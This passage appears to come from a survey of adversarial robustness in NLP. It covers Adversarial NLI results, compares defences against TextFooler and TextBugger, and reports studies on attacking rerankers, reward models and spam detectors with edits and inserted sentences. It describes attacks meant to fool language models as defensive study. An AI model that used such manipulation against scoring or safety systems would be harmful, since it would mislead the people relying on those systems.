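| 2 | RoBERTa models, trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.6% |

The training sets include failed attempts to fool the model, but the test sets contain only checked examples that fooled it. The next table gives accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI. The last two RoBERTa models also trained on an NLI version of a fact-checking dataset.

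| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT, with all three rounds added | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, with all three rounds added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

BERT scores zero on the first test set by design, because the set consists of examples that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa scores below 33% on the later rounds for a similar reason.

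Training on the new data raised scores on all three rounds and hardly changed scores on MultiNLI. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI examples with an equal number of new ones, RoBERTa's accuracy on first-round development data rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, so the improvement was not due to a larger training set.

In the last row of the table, a hypothesis-only model, which never received the passages, scored within three points of the full model on rounds 2 and 3, which casts doubt on what RoBERTa learned. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are extremely difficult. But the new training data raised the hypothesis-only model's score on round 3 from 32.2% to 42.8%, so the new hypotheses contain shortcuts of their own, and these could explain much of the full model's improvement on the later rounds.

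Training on the new data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on a test of numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on one of antonyms. Accuracy changed by half a point or less on tests of negation, word overlap and spelling errors, and on SNLI's hard examples. The workers had often used numbers to trick the model, doing so in 38% of a sample of first-round examples and 32% of a second-round sample. As with the HANS-like examples added to MultiNLI, the model improved mainly on the kinds of problem the new data contained.

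### Comparing defences under the same attacks

Wang and Lin's benchmark tests whether defences that need no synonym list protect a model from attacks it did not train on. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on the film-review sentences of SST-2. The TextBugger attack also uses misspellings. Training times are relative to ordinary fine-tuning and are for RoBERTa-base on the same data.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
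|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 2.6 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 1.1 |

Label smoothing trains the model to give a little probability to the wrong labels. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by 10 before the softmax during training. Scores of 4 and 0 would normally give probabilities of 98% and 2%, but after the division they give 60% and 40%.

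Temperature scaling did far better than perturbing vectors and required almost no extra computation. It is uncertain how much of the gain is real robustness. Wang and Lin acknowledge that badly calibrated confidence can weaken an attack that relies on it, as TextFooler does, without making the model more robust. They ran both attacks at their default settings, so their results cannot separate this effect from real robustness. On multiple-choice questions about social situations, temperature scaling raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by only 1.2 points, from 58.0% to 59.2%.

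Wang and Lin also propose a variant that raises the temperature when the model is uncertain, using $T = 10 + 0.5H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It beat the fixed temperature under TextFooler in all 12 combinations of model and classification dataset, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. With two labels, however, the temperature only ranges from 10 to about 10.35, so it's unclear why the variant helps.

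### Does protection carry over?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models against one kind of change to the text and tested them against others. The models were retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A change succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top or a worse answer above a better one. An unrelated sentence inserted into a good text only has to raise that text's score.

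In the tests on rerankers, the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits, so most editing attacks eventually succeeded. The number of rounds needed is therefore more informative than the success rate.

| Trained against | Rounds needed, simple edits | Rounds needed, swaps chosen by gradient | Inserted sentences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
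| Swaps chosen by gradient | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Perturbed vectors (PGD) | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training against one kind of edit gave substantial protection against the other but almost none against inserted text. Training against inserted text nearly eliminated the vulnerability to it but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. It made reward models harder to fool with edits, however, even more so than PGD did.

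Combining the methods gave the broadest protection without a clear loss of quality. The rerankers' average search score rose from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward models' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues then used reward models to train a chatbot. An AI judge preferred answers from the chatbot trained with the robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and those from the ordinary version in 40% to 43%, a small but statistically significant difference.

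Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found a similar limit in spam detection. They trained one BERT model on nine kinds of altered message and another on two. The second model caught nearly as much spam as the first, within 2.3 percentage points, on five other kinds that resemble one of those two. But it caught only 79.7% of spam on a structurally different kind, which changes how characters are encoded, while the first model caught 99.5%.

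The small gaps on similar changes are less impressive than they look, because BERT without adversarial training already caught 94% to 97% of those messages. It caught only 41.3% of messages with the different kind of change. The limited training therefore improved detection most on the kind of change to which it generalised least well, and it still left a fifth of that spam undetected.

Training on all nine kinds raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%. The increase matters more when spam is rare. If 5% of messages are spam, about one in seven messages flagged by the model trained this way is legitimate, compared with about one in 18 for the ordinary BERT.

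Salman and colleagues also combined the BERT trained on two kinds of change with two older networks that split text differently, and flagged a message if any one of the three classified it as spam. This caught about 90% of the messages with the unfamiliar change. Requiring a majority caught only 48.6%, because the change fooled the older networks too. Flagging on one classification wrongly flags more legitimate messages, so the researchers advise against the most sensitive settings for traffic such as bank alerts and one-time passwords.
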